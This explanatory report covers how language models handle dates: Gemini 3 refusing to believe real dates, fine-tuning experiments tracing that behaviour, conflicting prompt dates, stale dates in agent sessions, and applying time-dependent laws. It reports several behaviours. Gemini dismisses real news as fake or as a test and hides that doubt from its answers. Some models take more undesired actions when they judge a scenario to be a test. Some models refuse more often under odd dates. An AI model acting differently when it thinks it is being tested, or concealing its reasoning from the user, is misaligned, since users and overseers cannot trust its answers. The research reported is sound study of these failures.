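In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle conversations that resume after a long break. In one, a user who has booked a medical check-up for May 6 returns on June 5 and asks how to spend the evening. The researchers examined 346 replies that four models with visible reasoning gave after an appointment had passed. In 116 of them, the reasoning included the fact that the date had passed, but the answer treated the appointment as still to come. This happened in two thirds of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's replies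 and none of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's.

In 118 matched pairs, adding the current date to the user's message reduced the replies that treated the appointment as upcoming from 71 to 28. In 123 matched pairs, adding a note that the appointment date had passed reduced them from 73 to zero.

In *Before You Continue*, by contrast, stating the elapsed time fixed fewer than half of the missed violations, even in the set of conversations where it helped most. The two studies differ both in their tasks and in the help they gave the model. With 85 minutes left before an appointment, the model in *Before You Continue* still has to compare that time with the two-hour rule, whereas Su and colleagues had already made the comparison for their model.

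### The missing experiment

To find out whether the associative year affects how a model applies time-dependent rules, researchers would need to change that year and see whether the model's answers change. They could do this with an open model in four steps.

1. **Choose rule changes the model knows about.** Laws passed before the cutoff that take effect after it would work well. Alabama's app store law, due to take effect in 2027, would suit a model trained on text up to mid-2026. The researchers should first ask about each change directly and drop any the model doesn't know. Otherwise, a wrong answer might only show that the model never learned the new rule.
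2. **Vary the stated date.** Remove any hidden date from the prompt, then supply several dates before and after each law takes effect. One date on each side isn't enough. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, found that changing only the date moved nine models' scores on school mathematics by 7.75 percentage points on average between the best and worst days, though the problems had nothing to do with time.
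3. **Ask three kinds of question.** *Before You Continue* provides a design to adapt. Ask whether the law is in force yet. Then ask an ordinary question whose answer depends on it, such as whether a 15-year-old can download an app without a parent's consent. Finally, repeat the ordinary question with a line stating whether the law is in force. Score which version of the rule the model applies, not whether it mentions the date.
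4. **Move the associative year.** Use a weight edit to shift the tense from 2026 to 2028, keep the prompts the same, and repeat the questions. Include unrelated questions to check that the edit hasn't damaged the model in general.

Suppose the prompt gives a date in 2028 and the unedited model applies the old app store rule. If the edited model applies the new rule, the associative year affects more than grammar, and developers would have a reason to update it along with the date in the prompt. If both models apply the old rule but switch to the new one when the prompt states that the law is in force, the tense is probably harmless. Developers should then focus on getting models to compare the two dates before they answer.

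## Gemini 3 and the dates it did not believe

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told Google's Gemini 3 that the year was 2025, and the model accused him of trying to trick it. This is an example of date disbelief, which means treating a true current date, or documents that carry it, as fictional, simulated or a test. It differs from the lagging verb tenses in the Stanford study because a model that assumes an old date can still accept the correct year from a user, whereas Gemini 3 disputed it.

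Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had access to Gemini 3 one day before its public release on November 18. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, a reprint of a TechCrunch report, Karpathy showed the model news articles, images and Google search results as evidence that it was 2025. The model called them AI-generated fakes and described what it called "dead giveaways" in the images. Karpathy then noticed that the Google Search tool was off. With search on, the model confirmed the headlines, including a delay to the video game Grand Theft Auto VI, and accepted the date, writing that its "internal clock was wrong."

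Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* mentions training data that ended in 2024 and the lack of an internet connection as causes. These explain why the model didn't know the date, but not why it dismissed the evidence, since a model without recent news could have treated the articles as recent news. Karpathy also suspected that this was an early version with an outdated system prompt. If that prompt contained an old date, the model had to choose between the prompt's date and the user's, and preferring the system prompt to an unknown user would be easier to defend.

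### Other conversations

Gemini 2.5 had behaved similarly months earlier. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the model attributed dates in 2025 to a faulty clock in the user's computer. When the user questioned this, it apologised, then described April 3, 2025 as "only about a year from now". In another thread, *Gemini 2.5 Web browsing cutoff of June 20, 2024?*, a user uploaded pages from NPR, TIME and Wikipedia about events in early 2025. The model agreed that the pages were consistent with each other and with the user's date of March 31, 2025, but still gave the current date as June 20, 2024.

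*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* (Alice Blair, 2025) describes using the newly released Gemini 3 to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI. The system prompt gave the correct date, November 18, 2025. In its reasoning, the model treated that date as being in the future, the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario" and GPT-5 as a model that didn't exist. It then returned ordinary editing suggestions, with no hint that it had taken the newsletter for fiction.

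*Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (Jeff Kaufman, February 2026) contains excerpts from Gemini 3's reasoning on everyday questions with search turned on. Asked who leads the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but first it reasoned that the search results suggested "alternate reality or satire". For a question about the vice president hosting a radio show, it called the results "almost certainly simulated" and inferred that it was being tested. It counted the date in its prompt, February 12, 2026, as further evidence of a test.

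Kaufman found that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, after spending a lot of time and text on the supposed hypothetical. So someone who reads only the answers would miss most of the problem. The excerpts are also imperfect evidence of the model's reasoning, because Google shows users only a summary of it.

In Kaufman's excerpts, the model treated Donald Trump's election victory as counterfactual, although the election took place in November 2024 and Google gives January 2025 as the knowledge cutoff for the related Gemini 3 Flash. The thin coverage of the last months before a model's cutoff, which the news tests measured, would explain this. If so, a model can treat real events as counterfactual even when they happened before its announced cutoff.

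The gap between training cutoff and release also kept growing. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on February 19, 2026, still with a January 2025 cutoff, according to *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026), so the model was more than a year behind at release. Companies commonly post-train several releases from one pretrained model because pretraining is expensive, according to the paper. Each new release then starts with a larger gap than the last.

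### Google DeepMind's experiments

In June 2026, the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind published *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, which traces the behaviour to particular training examples. The team calls the behaviour date confusion and measures it with 800 prompts that ask a model to summarise documents dated 2026. A second model reads each response, including the reasoning, and flags any doubt that it is 2026. The score is the percentage of responses it flags.

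The team then looked for the part of training that produces the doubt.

1. Start with the base version of Gemini 3 Flash, which has been through pretraining only.
2. Take 10,000 random prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, a later model in Ai2's open family. Olmo 3 doesn't show date confusion.
3. Collect several sets of answers to those same prompts. One set is the original Olmo data, which the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 wrote. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote another.
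4. Fine-tune a copy of the base model on each set and run the 800 summaries.

Date confusion persisted when the model was trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when it was trained on answers from Olmo, Kimi or GLM. All the trained copies had the same pretraining and saw the same prompts, so the difference must come from the answers. Each copy's scores broadly followed those of the model that wrote its answers, but were consistently lower.

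Next, the team mixed the two sets of answers. When it chose between Gemini and Olmo answers at random, the score rose smoothly with Gemini's share. As a baseline, the team used a straight line between the two extremes:

$$S_{\text{expected}} = S_{\text{Olmo}} + f\,(S_{\text{Gemini}} - S_{\text{Olmo}})$$

where $f$ is the fraction of answers from Gemini. A random 734 of the 10,000 answers should therefore produce about 7% of the full effect.

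The team then picked out the 734 prompts for which either the Gemini or the Olmo answer mentioned a date. These had far more influence than their number would suggest. The text of the post reports the direction of each result without percentages:

| Answers to the 734 prompts | Answers to the other 9,266 | Date confusion after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Present |
| Olmo data | Olmo data | Little or none |
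| Gemini | Olmo data | Present |
| Olmo data | Gemini | Little or none |
| Prompts deleted | Gemini | Present, almost unchanged |
| Prompts deleted | Olmo data | Little or none |

The fifth row is surprising. Deleting training answers that mention dates barely reduces a model's date disbelief, though a developer would naturally try it, while replacing them with another model's answers works.

DeepMind thinks the date examples are the strongest source of date disbelief, but that the disbelief is also consistent with the rest of Gemini's answers, so it reappears when those examples are removed. Replacing the examples presumably works because the new ones show the model a different way to handle dates. The team doesn't know which features of the remaining answers produce the behaviour. In the Stanford experiments, too, changing the years in the fine-tuning data affected the year a model stated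 more than deleting them did.

These models had not gone through the reinforcement learning that Google adds before release. Google DeepMind's companion post, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, compared such models with the released ones on a range of safety tests and found them very similar. The date results therefore probably apply to the released models too.

Outside checks are less clear. In *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, Arthur Conmy (2026) gave 64 documents dated 2026 to each of eleven models: eight Gemma or Gemini 2.5 models and three newer, small Gemini models. None of the 704 responses expressed doubt about the year. But one of the eleven was Gemini 3 Flash, which shows date confusion in DeepMind's test, so Conmy concluded that the task might be too weak to detect a low rate. If a model doubts the date at rate $p$ on these documents, the chance of seeing no cases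 in 64 responses is $(1-p)^{64}$, which falls below 5% only when $p$ exceeds about 4.6%. A model that doubts the date in one response out of thirty would have about an 11% chance of showing no cases.

A reader who commented on the Google DeepMind post found date disbelief in two Gemma models, but not much more than in Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. The reader described the testing as quick and gave no figures, but the result is still a reason not to assume that only Google's models have this problem.

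### Possible causes

DeepMind's experiments show how one model passes the behaviour to the next, but not how the first model acquired it. There are three main explanations for the first model's behaviour.

If a model's training text ends in January 2025, that text mentions 2026 mostly in novels, predictions and plans, so the model might treat anything dated 2026 as one of these. Gemini's reasoning fits this explanation well. It called Blair's newsletter fiction, and in Kaufman's examples it took a question about the events of 2026 for a request for predictions. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the copies of Gemini 3 Flash fine-tuned on answers from Olmo, Kimi or GLM were pretrained on the same novels and forecasts. Pretraining may make a model able to take 2026 material for fiction or forecasts, but fine-tuning seems to determine whether it does.

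Blair suggested that Google had trained Gemini 3 too heavily on evaluations, so that it now responds as if it were being tested. The model could also reproduce the BIG-bench canary string, a marker that benchmark authors put in their files so that developers can exclude those files from training. Gemini 3 therefore probably trained on some benchmark material, although the string also appears on other web pages.

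DeepMind's results count against this explanation. In 2,327 of the 10,000 prompts, the Gemini or Olmo answer mentioned that the model might be in a simulation. Changing the answers to those prompts affected date confusion no more than expected from their share of the data. If suspicion of tests caused the disbelief, changing them should have had a disproportionate effect. The disbelief may well cause the suspicion instead. In Kaufman's example, the model first found the date implausible and then used that as evidence of a test. None of this rules out Blair's theory for an earlier model, which could have learned the habit from evaluations and passed it on through its answers.

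**Resistance to planted text.** Companies train models to resist prompt injection, where someone hides false information or instructions in a web page or file. A commenter on Kaufman's post wondered whether this training also makes models doubt true but surprising news. Karpathy's experience fits this explanation, since the model rejected headlines from a user and accepted them from its own search tool. Kaufman's examples don't fit as well, because the model doubted the results of its own searches. Gemini 2.5 blamed a computer's clock, which doesn't look like a defence against an attacker either. This explanation has the least evidence of the three. Someone could test it by giving a model the same article as a user's upload, as a search result and in the system prompt, then comparing how often the model calls it fake in each case.

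*Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* points out that post-training can include material from after the knowledge cutoff. Whatever the original cause of the problem, Google could therefore add examples in which the assistant reads a document from after the cutoff, accepts its date and continues with the task. DeepMind's replacement results suggest that a fairly small number of examples might be enough, and adding them would cost much less than a new round of pretraining.

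### "Remember it is 2026 this year"

As a workaround, Google's developer guide *Prompt design strategies* suggests adding two clauses to the system instructions of Gemini 3 Flash. The first clause tells the model to follow the date supplied to it when writing search queries for time-sensitive questions, and ends "Remember it is 2026 this year." An earlier version reportedly said 2025. The second clause states that the model's knowledge cutoff is January 2025.

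The first clause addresses a real problem, since models do add outdated years to their searches. But it covers only the wording of searches and doesn't tell the model to believe what it finds. In Kaufman's examples, the model already had the correct date but didn't believe it.

The cutoff clause may do more to reduce disbelief, because it explains why real news can be unfamiliar to the model. If the model's knowledge ends in January 2025 and the date is February 2026, it will be missing a year of events. Google doesn't give figures for the effect of either clause.

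A year typed by hand also has to be updated every January. If a developer copies the clause into an app on December 5, 2026, it becomes false in less than four weeks. A company with forty saved prompts has to find and edit the line in each one. If it misses one, the software will supply a date in 2027 while the clause still gives the year as 2026. This conflict can cause errors because it again gives the model a reason to reject the true date.

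A full date in a prompt goes out of date even faster, by the next day. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future :-)*, a post on Google's forum, raoul reported that Gemini treated a log from 2026 as containing a bug. A reply suggested adding a line such as "Today is January 8, 2026" to the prompt.

The solution is to have software fill in the date from a clock, as in the Claude Haiku 4.5 prompt, and to write the clause without a year. Developers could write in it that the supplied date is real and will usually be later than the model's training data, so unfamiliar events are normal. The only fixed date left would be the knowledge cutoff, which changes only when the developer switches models.

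A model given the correct date still lacks facts about newer events. In the forum post *Gemini lives in 2024*, Spaceaveiro describes setting the right date on a free account but not finding a way to search for newer events. Someone replied with a recommendation to turn on Google Search, which is what worked for Karpathy.

### What happens to a real rule

Alabama's new age of medical consent, 16, took effect nine months after Gemini 3 Flash's knowledge cutoff. Suppose a parent uploads the medical board's notice and asks whether their 15-year-old can get a filling without parental consent. A model that treats the date as false could err in two ways.

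The model could dismiss the notice as fake and answer from the old law. This is worse than lacking information about the change, because the parent has supplied the correct rule and the answer could steer them away from it. A parent who isn't sure of the law might well believe a confident list of signs that the notice is forged.

Or the model could apply the new rule as part of a story. It would correctly answer that the child needs a parent's consent, but it would have less reason to check for exceptions or warn about consequences, because it would think no real child was affected. There is some evidence that this attitude affects what models do. *Models may behave worse when eval aware* found that Gemini sometimes took more undesired actions when its reasoning described a test environment as contrived. Typically, it treated the situation as a puzzle to solve by unconventional means, or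 as a simulation without consequences. The study wasn't about dates or legal rules, but an assistant that deletes customer records after a retention period could cause real damage if it thought the date was invented and therefore the records were too.

In the forum post *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user described a smaller failure of this kind. Gemini was converting a website to another format and offered to add references for some of the user's claims. All the links were dead, and the user concluded that the model had made them up. The model then explained why it had treated 2026 as the future. That mistake may not have caused the dead links, since models also invent links for other reasons. Gemini's ordinary chat app gave the same user several good, current links.

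A model that rejects a correct date can also misapply a rule it has learned correctly. If a customer's receipt is dated November 20, 2026 and the model treats the year as a misprint for 2024, it will refuse a return that is well within a shop's 30-day limit.

The underlying mistake is to treat unfamiliarity as evidence of fakery. Let $u$ mean that a document describes events the model doesn't recognise. The odds that the document is genuine are then

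$$\frac{P(\text{genuine}\mid u)}{P(\text{fake}\mid u)}=\frac{P(\text{genuine})}{P(\text{fake})}\times\frac{P(u\mid\text{genuine})}{P(u\mid\text{fake})}$$

For a document dated a year after the cutoff, both probabilities in the last fraction are close to 1, because real and invented news from that year would be equally unfamiliar to the model. The fraction is therefore about 1, and the model should be no more suspicious than it was before reading the document.

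This doesn't require Gemini to accept every uploaded statute. Google's prompting guide includes another optional clause telling the model to rely only on the supplied text and treat it as "the absolute limit of truth". With that clause, Gemini would not dismiss the Alabama notice, but it would also accept a forged notice setting the age at 12.

It would be better for the model to judge the date and the claim separately. It should accept that a notice from October 2025 can exist, then check the new age with the medical board if it can search. If it can't, it should tell the parent that the notice gives the age as 16, that this is newer than its own information, and that the dentist's office can confirm it. The model should state any remaining doubt in the answer, where the parent can act on it, and not only in its reasoning, as it did with Blair's newsletter edits.

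### Gemini 4

It is unclear whether Gemini 4 still disbelieves the date, because nobody appears to have published a test of this. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but a model can accept the date and still suspect a test. Conmy's test found no problem in the intermediate Gemini 3.5 Flash, but that doesn't help much because it also found none in Gemini 3 Flash.

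A useful test would include Gemini 3 Flash for comparison, with prompts known to trigger its disbelief. DeepMind's 800 prompts would be ideal, and the reader who tested the Gemma models has asked the team to release them. Gemini 4 would need documents dated after its own cutoff. Some should be real notices of changes in the law, each followed by a question whose answer depends on the change. The testers should score the answer separately from the reasoning, because Gemini 3 often gave the right answer while treating the present as fiction.

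## When a prompt contains a wrong date or two different dates

The date in a prompt can be wrong, or a prompt can contain two dates that disagree. A developer describes such a conflict in *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a post on OpenAI's forum. While testing an agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task in several steps, the developer told models to behave as though the date were February 6, 2026. But OpenAI had added the real date, February 12, to the models' prompts in a message that developers don't write and can't switch off.

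The developer asked four models what the date was and whether anything had confused them:

| Model | Date it gave | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | February 6 | The instruction to treat that day as today left no ambiguity |
| GPT-5 mini | February 12 | The developer's date conflicted with the system message, and it follows the system message |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | February 6 | The system instruction set the date explicitly |
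| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | February 6 | Nothing was confusing |

All four models reported high confidence, but only the two OpenAI models clearly had conflicting dates to resolve. Google's models don't receive OpenAI's hidden message, so the Gemini answers show that those models accept a developer's date, not that they handle conflicts better. GPT-5 mini gave the answer the developer didn't want, but it reported the conflict. GPT-5.2's notes gave no hint that the prompt contained another date.

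The agent's task was to read search results saved on a certain day and pick the best next date for an appointment. Suppose the results list free appointments on February 9 and February 16. On February 6, the right choice is the 9th. A model that uses February 12 as the current date will choose the 16th, and the test will mark it wrong although its reasoning is sound. If the developer reruns the test in March, both appointments are in the past. The score can change from week to week even if the model and the developer's prompt stay the same.

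The test creates a conflict that wouldn't arise in normal use, where the developer's date and OpenAI's would match, so it measures how a model chooses between conflicting dates. The developer asked OpenAI for a way to remove or override the hidden date. Someone who replied had tried and failed to do so, and quoted hidden instructions that tell the model to follow defaults for formatting, length and tone "unless user or developer instructions explicitly override them". If OpenAI applied the same principle to the date, GPT-5 mini should have answered February 6.

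Without an override, the developer could move every date in the saved search results forward to match the day of the test. That would be laborious, and weekdays and public holidays would no longer match the dates.

### What a date does to unrelated answers

*The Date You Didn't Set* (November 2026) measured how much the date in a system prompt affects answers to questions that have nothing to do with time. It tested six open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, whose prompt formats all include a date. Only that date changed between runs. The questions and software stayed the same, and the models always chose the most probable next token. Repeating a date reproduced every answer exactly, so any difference in answers between two dates came from the date.

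Each model answered 96 questions from each of four benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K (school mathematics), IFEval (instructions about form, such as avoiding commas) and HumanEval (programming). The researchers compared nine plausible dates between 2024 and 2026. Switching from one date to another changed whether the answer was correct for a median of 6.6% of questions. Most of these changes cancelled out, so accuracy typically moved by only 2.3 percentage points. Moving the date by one day changed 4.3% of results, about as many as changed when the computer processed a different number of questions at once.

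The researchers then ran an automated search for dates of any year that would disrupt the models most. The table gives the largest accuracy loss they found on any of the four benchmarks, in percentage points:

| Model | Results that change between two plausible dates | Largest loss, plausible dates | Largest loss, dates outside 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.0% | 6.2 | 20.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.3% | 5.2 | 36.5 |
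| SmolLM3 3B | 15.9% | 9.4 | 4.2 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 5.9% | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.7% | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 9.5% | 12.5 | 15.6 |

SmolLM3 appears to do better on strange dates because the plausible column shows the worst result from about 14 dates, while the last column shows the worse result from at most two. Only the two Llama models had statistically significant losses, and only at dates outside 2024–2026. With 96 questions per benchmark, the study could easily have missed small losses elsewhere.

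The dates that lowered the Llama models' scores included days in 1941, 1963 and 3846. The models mostly lost points by refusing to answer. Refusals made up 61% of the answers that Llama 3.2 3B newly got wrong on MMLU and IFEval, and the model often objected to the date. In one case it answered the question, but first complained that July 1, 1963 was "not a valid date". The complaint contained several commas, which broke the question's instruction to use none.

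Some dates also made models refuse more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Llama 3.2 3B normally refused 6% of these, but refused up to 22% when given some dates far from the present. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate rose from 9% to as much as 31%. No plausible date significantly raised refusals in any model.

The conflict with the knowledge cutoff explains part of the loss. Both Llama formats print a cutoff of December 2023 directly above the date. Moving Llama 3.2 3B's cutoff to before the 1941 and 1963 dates removed most of the loss, but moving it to the year 3000 also removed 40% to 61%, even though both dates still came before the cutoff. The year alone doesn't explain the loss either. With the day fixed at July 14, no year from 1 to 9999 lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on mathematics or exam questions by more than 5.2 points. The large losses came from particular combinations of day,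 month and year that a clock is very unlikely to produce. January 1 of 1970 and of 2000, which misconfigured computers do report, had effects similar to those of random dates.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the larger swings on school mathematics between the best and worst days of a whole year, and no date was consistently better across models or tasks. In one model they checked, rewording the system prompt changed accuracy as much as changing the date did. On questions like these, the date seems to act mostly as noise. It still complicates testing. GPT-5.1, which also receives a hidden date, varied by up to 4% on one benchmark within a week.

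### When the answer should depend on the date

A wrong date does more damage when the question is about a time-dependent rule. Prompt formats can supply a wrong date even when nobody mistypes one. According to *The Date You Didn't Set*, Llama 3.1's format gives July 26, 2024 as today's date unless the developer's software passes in another. An app built on it could tell the model in December 2026 that it is July 2024. If a parent then pasted in Alabama's current law on medical consent, the model would have reason to describe the age of 16 as a future change. The Granite and Mistral formats instead risk leaving the date out, because they put it in a default system message that is replaced when developers write their own.

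*ViAdminShift* shows how strongly a wrong date can affect answers about facts that have changed. Some of its questions concern wards that Vietnam's 2025 reform merged into others. On 80 such wards, Claude Opus 5.5 normally gave the old answer alone 6% of the time. When the system prompt gave the date as January 1, 2025, before the reform, every model tested, including Opus 5.5, gave the old answer alone at least 80% of the time. This is reasonable if the date is right, but if it is wrong, the model leaves out a change it could have reported.

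*ViAdminShift* found that a current date in the system prompt was much less effective at producing the new answer than an "as of" date at the start of the question. It tested eight models with step-by-step reasoning turned off. Moving the date into the question lowered the share of purely old answers in all eight, by 74 percentage points for GPT-6, though one model's drop was small enough to be due to chance. Even then, most of the models gave outdated answers between 10% and 86% of the time, while Claude Sonnet did so only 1% of the time. An "as of" instruction in the system prompt helped only three models and made GPT-5.6 Terra worse.

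Developers could use this by having software add the date to each question about a rule, instead of relying on a date given thousands of words earlier. But if the software's date is wrong, adding it to each question would probably make the error more influential too.

### Dates that go stale in long sessions

A correct date in a prompt becomes wrong when a conversation continues past midnight. In June 2026, a user of the coding tool Cursor asked an agent, in Japanese, to process "today's" batch of files. It was June 23, but the agent worked on the folder for June 22. In a reply to the user's report, *Agent interprets「今日」from chat summary instead of current session date*, someone apparently on Cursor's staff said that a chat keeps the date it received at the start, and that its running summary can also point to the previous day's folder. They recommended starting a new chat each day or naming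 the date explicitly.

Resuming a session can cause the same problem. Release notes for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, reproduced in *Compare Versions*, list a fix for background sessions that didn't tell the model the correct date after the computer had been asleep. Some people regularly resume old sessions. Willison (2026), in *24th April 2026*, counted 11 open Claude Code sessions on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in recently started ones.

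OpenAI has written code that reminds its coding agent, Codex, of the time during a session. *Giving Codex CLI a Clock* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that the software inserts the current time after a set number of requests to the model. It also does this whenever it condenses the conversation's history, because the condensed version could lose the earlier reminder. Between reminders, the model can call a clock tool. If the clock fails, Codex stops with an error, which is better for an agent that schedules things than continuing with yesterday's date.

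The reminders use UTC, the international reference time, which can differ from the user's date. At 10 p.m. in California during the summer, it is 5 a.m. the next day in UTC, so an agent told to do something "tomorrow" may do it a day late. Moving thresholds, such as the year when books go out of copyright, have the same problem. At 7 p.m. on December 31 in Alabama, it is already the next year in UTC, so an assistant using UTC would treat another year's worth of books as out of copyright five hours early. The prompt should therefore include the user's time zone as well as the time.

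### Why an agent can't keep track of the date itself

An agent given a session's start time could in principle add the time it had spent working, but models are bad at estimating this. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models to estimate how long they would take on each of 68 tasks. The median estimate was about six times too long for GPT-5 and 3.6 times too long for GPT-4o, while two small open models guessed too low. On longer tasks with tools, GPT-4o's estimate afterwards was "30 seconds" for work that had taken ten minutes. A model can't tell from the text it generates how fast the hardware is, how long a tool took to respond, or how much time passed between a user's messages.

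Timestamps supply the missing information, but models often don't act on it. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* took 1,864 conversations and gave each one three different gaps before the user's last question. People judged whether the agent should look the information up again or answer from what it had already found. The researchers kept the cases on which people largely agreed, and scored models as follows:

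$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{needed lookups made}}{\text{needed lookups}}+\frac{\text{unneeded lookups avoided}}{\text{unneeded lookups}}\right)$$

Guessing scores 50%. Without timestamps, the best of the 18 models scored just above 55%, and with a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. The timestamps made most models look things up more often, even when people thought it unnecessary. Models also looked things up more often in conversations with more messages, with or without timestamps. They may have used the number of messages as a rough substitute for elapsed time, which would fail badly for a two-message chat resumed after a month.

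Telling the models to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples clearly helped a few reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini. Training small open models on the human judgments produced much larger gains.

Access to a clock isn't enough either. In the experiments by Su and colleagues on resumed conversations, four models with visible reasoning checked the clock in 93.5% of their replies when the prompt had no date. But of the 92 replies that followed a clock check and came after the appointment had passed, 42 still treated it as upcoming. When the researchers inserted the clock's reading themselves, the error appeared in 18 of 93 replies after a 30-day break and in 30 of 93 after a 120-day break. The saved notes included a plan to rest "tonight" and continue "tomorrow". Su and colleagues suggest that models interpret such words relative to the day the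 user returns, which would make an expired plan seem current.

Adding a note that the appointment date had passed eliminated this error, but it may have led the models to write as if the user had attended. In 102 of 189 replies with the note, they used words associated with a completed appointment, although nothing in the conversation showed whether the user had gone. The count includes cautious wording, so it overstates the problem. Still, if a customer returns to a chat after a 30-day return period has ended, the assistant should treat the deadline as passed without assuming that the customer missed it, since they may already have posted the parcel.

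### Is it a claim or an exercise?

When a prompt contains two dates, a model should first check whether they refer to the same thing. "Behave as though today's date is 2026-02-06" is an instruction for doing a task, not a claim about the real date. GPT-5 mini treated the developer's instruction and OpenAI's date as conflicting, but they were compatible because the real date was February 12 and the exercise was set on February 6.

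Models can very reliably follow a date set for an exercise when nothing contradicts it. Su and colleagues asked five models to answer as of a named date and set the clock tool to the same date. All 70 replies treated an appointment as upcoming when the named date was 15 days before it, and none of 69 did when the named date was 30 days after it. OpenAI's hidden date is a harder case because the clock and the exercise date disagree.

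"Today is February 6" in a developer's prompt could set the date for an exercise or just be out of date. If all the search results in the prompt also stop on that day, an exercise is more likely. The developer could make the purpose clear by telling the model to use February 6 for the exercise even if another message gives a later date. The forum thread doesn't include a test of such wording, so it is unclear whether it would have changed GPT-5 mini's answer.

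A date set for an exercise should apply only within that exercise. If the scheduling agent can send real invitations, it needs the real date before sending one, since nobody can attend a meeting on February 9 if it is already February 12. If a user born in September 2008 asks an assistant in August 2026 to pretend it is October, the assistant could explain which rules would apply to an 18-year-old, but it should keep treating the user as a minor.

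### Weighing two claims about the real date

If a prompt gives two different dates as today's, the model can first rule out any date before its training data ends, since nobody could have used it then. In *Incorrect “Today’s date” in AI context (year off by one)*, a Cursor user reported in February 2026 that the tool had given the model 2025 as the current year, although the computer's clock was right. A model with training data up to July 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, could have ruled out February 2025. For this check, events the model clearly recalls are a safer guide than a cutoff stated in the prompt, which can be false, as developers reported for GPT-5.4.

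The training cutoff does not limit how late the current date can be. A date two years after the cutoff is ordinary. A year like 3846 is almost certainly an error, but the model should still solve a mathematics problem whose answer is the same in any year. It should mention the error only if the date affects the answer.

If both dates are possible, the model should consider how each source got its date. Software that reads a clock for every message is better evidence than a date saved at the start of a chat or a line that someone typed months ago. A source's authority to give instructions doesn't make its date more accurate. Models generally give system messages priority over users, which makes sense for instructions, but the Cursor user could see a calendar on June 23, while the system's date was a day old.

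A date that was correct when written falls behind the current date if nobody updates it. So if two dates are a few days or weeks apart and neither source has a reason to mislead, the later one is usually right. But a UTC clock can be a day ahead of the user's local date, and an invoice may list a payment date that is still in the future.

Agreement between sources counts only if they are independent. The Cursor agent had two signs that it was June 22: the date in its prompt and the summary of its earlier work. Both came from the previous day, so the second added little evidence to the first. A file saved on June 23 or a timestamp from a web server would have been new evidence.

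Finally, a stated date can be used to change a model's behaviour, so the model should be more careful when the person who supplies it would benefit from a particular answer. The Cursor user had nothing to gain from a false date, which only led to the wrong folder. A customer whose return period ended yesterday could gain a refund by insisting that it is still last week. The assistant can check a clock if it has one. Otherwise it can give the last day for returns and leave the decision to the shop's own system, which has a clock. It doesn't need to accuse the customer of lying, and it can still use the customer's date for things that don't affect the refund, such as working out when a replacement might arrive.

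An agent should state the date it plans to use before acting on it if that date may be stale. If the Cursor agent had written "I'll process the folder for June 22" and waited for a reply, the user could have corrected the date before the agent touched any files.

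## Which version of a law applies: tests on German and Chinese statutes

An assistant that knows today's date can still apply a superseded rule to a recent event, as with Alabama's age of medical consent. It can also apply the newest rule to an event that an older one governs, a mistake researchers call recency bias.

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tests models for both errors on German statutes. In one question, a tenant receives notice to leave on February 10, 2025 and emails the landlord an objection on grounds of hardship on February 20. The landlord rejects it because it isn't a letter signed by hand. This would have been correct until the end of 2024, but on January 1, 2025, an act meant to reduce bureaucracy relaxed the requirement from written form to text form, as the legal publisher Haufe explains. An email counts as text form, so the objection is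 valid, but a model that has learned only the old rule would answer that it is invalid.

Another question tests for the opposite mistake. On March 3, 2017, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver without asking a judge, although one is available. That was unlawful at the time. Since August 24, 2017, the police have been able to order such samples themselves, so a model that applies current law would wrongly approve the order.

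Both questions give the date of the event, so the as-of date is clear.

### 312 questions about German law

Prior and colleagues started from past versions of six statutes, including the Civil Code, the Income Tax Act and the Code of Criminal Procedure. Germany has no official machine-readable record of these versions, so the researchers used buzer.de, a private website. A Gemini model compared successive versions of a provision and wrote questions whose answers depend on the difference. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer checked 697 questions and kept 312. They rejected some because both versions of the law led to the same result, and others because the model's answer contained legal errors.

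Of the 312 questions, 115 depend on a change after November 1, 2024, as the tenant's does. The researchers gave these to ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose training data ends before that date. The other 197 concern events to which an older version of the law applies, and 84 of them combine several provisions. In one, an auditor's careless report of March 2020 costs a company €1.2 million. The law at the time capped the auditor's liability at €1 million, but the cap for such companies is now €1.5 million, so a model that applies current law would award the full loss. The researchers gave the 197 questions to ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, which were leading models at the time of the test, but several generations have followed.

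### Filtering by as-of date

The models answered from memory, with web search, or with statutes that software had filtered by date. The filtered setting had two variants, which differ in how they find the relevant paragraphs. For the tenant's question, filtering works like this:

1. Software searches the question for a date and finds February 2025.
2. It discards every version of a provision that was not in force on that date. The rule that accepts email stays, and the rule that requires a signature goes.
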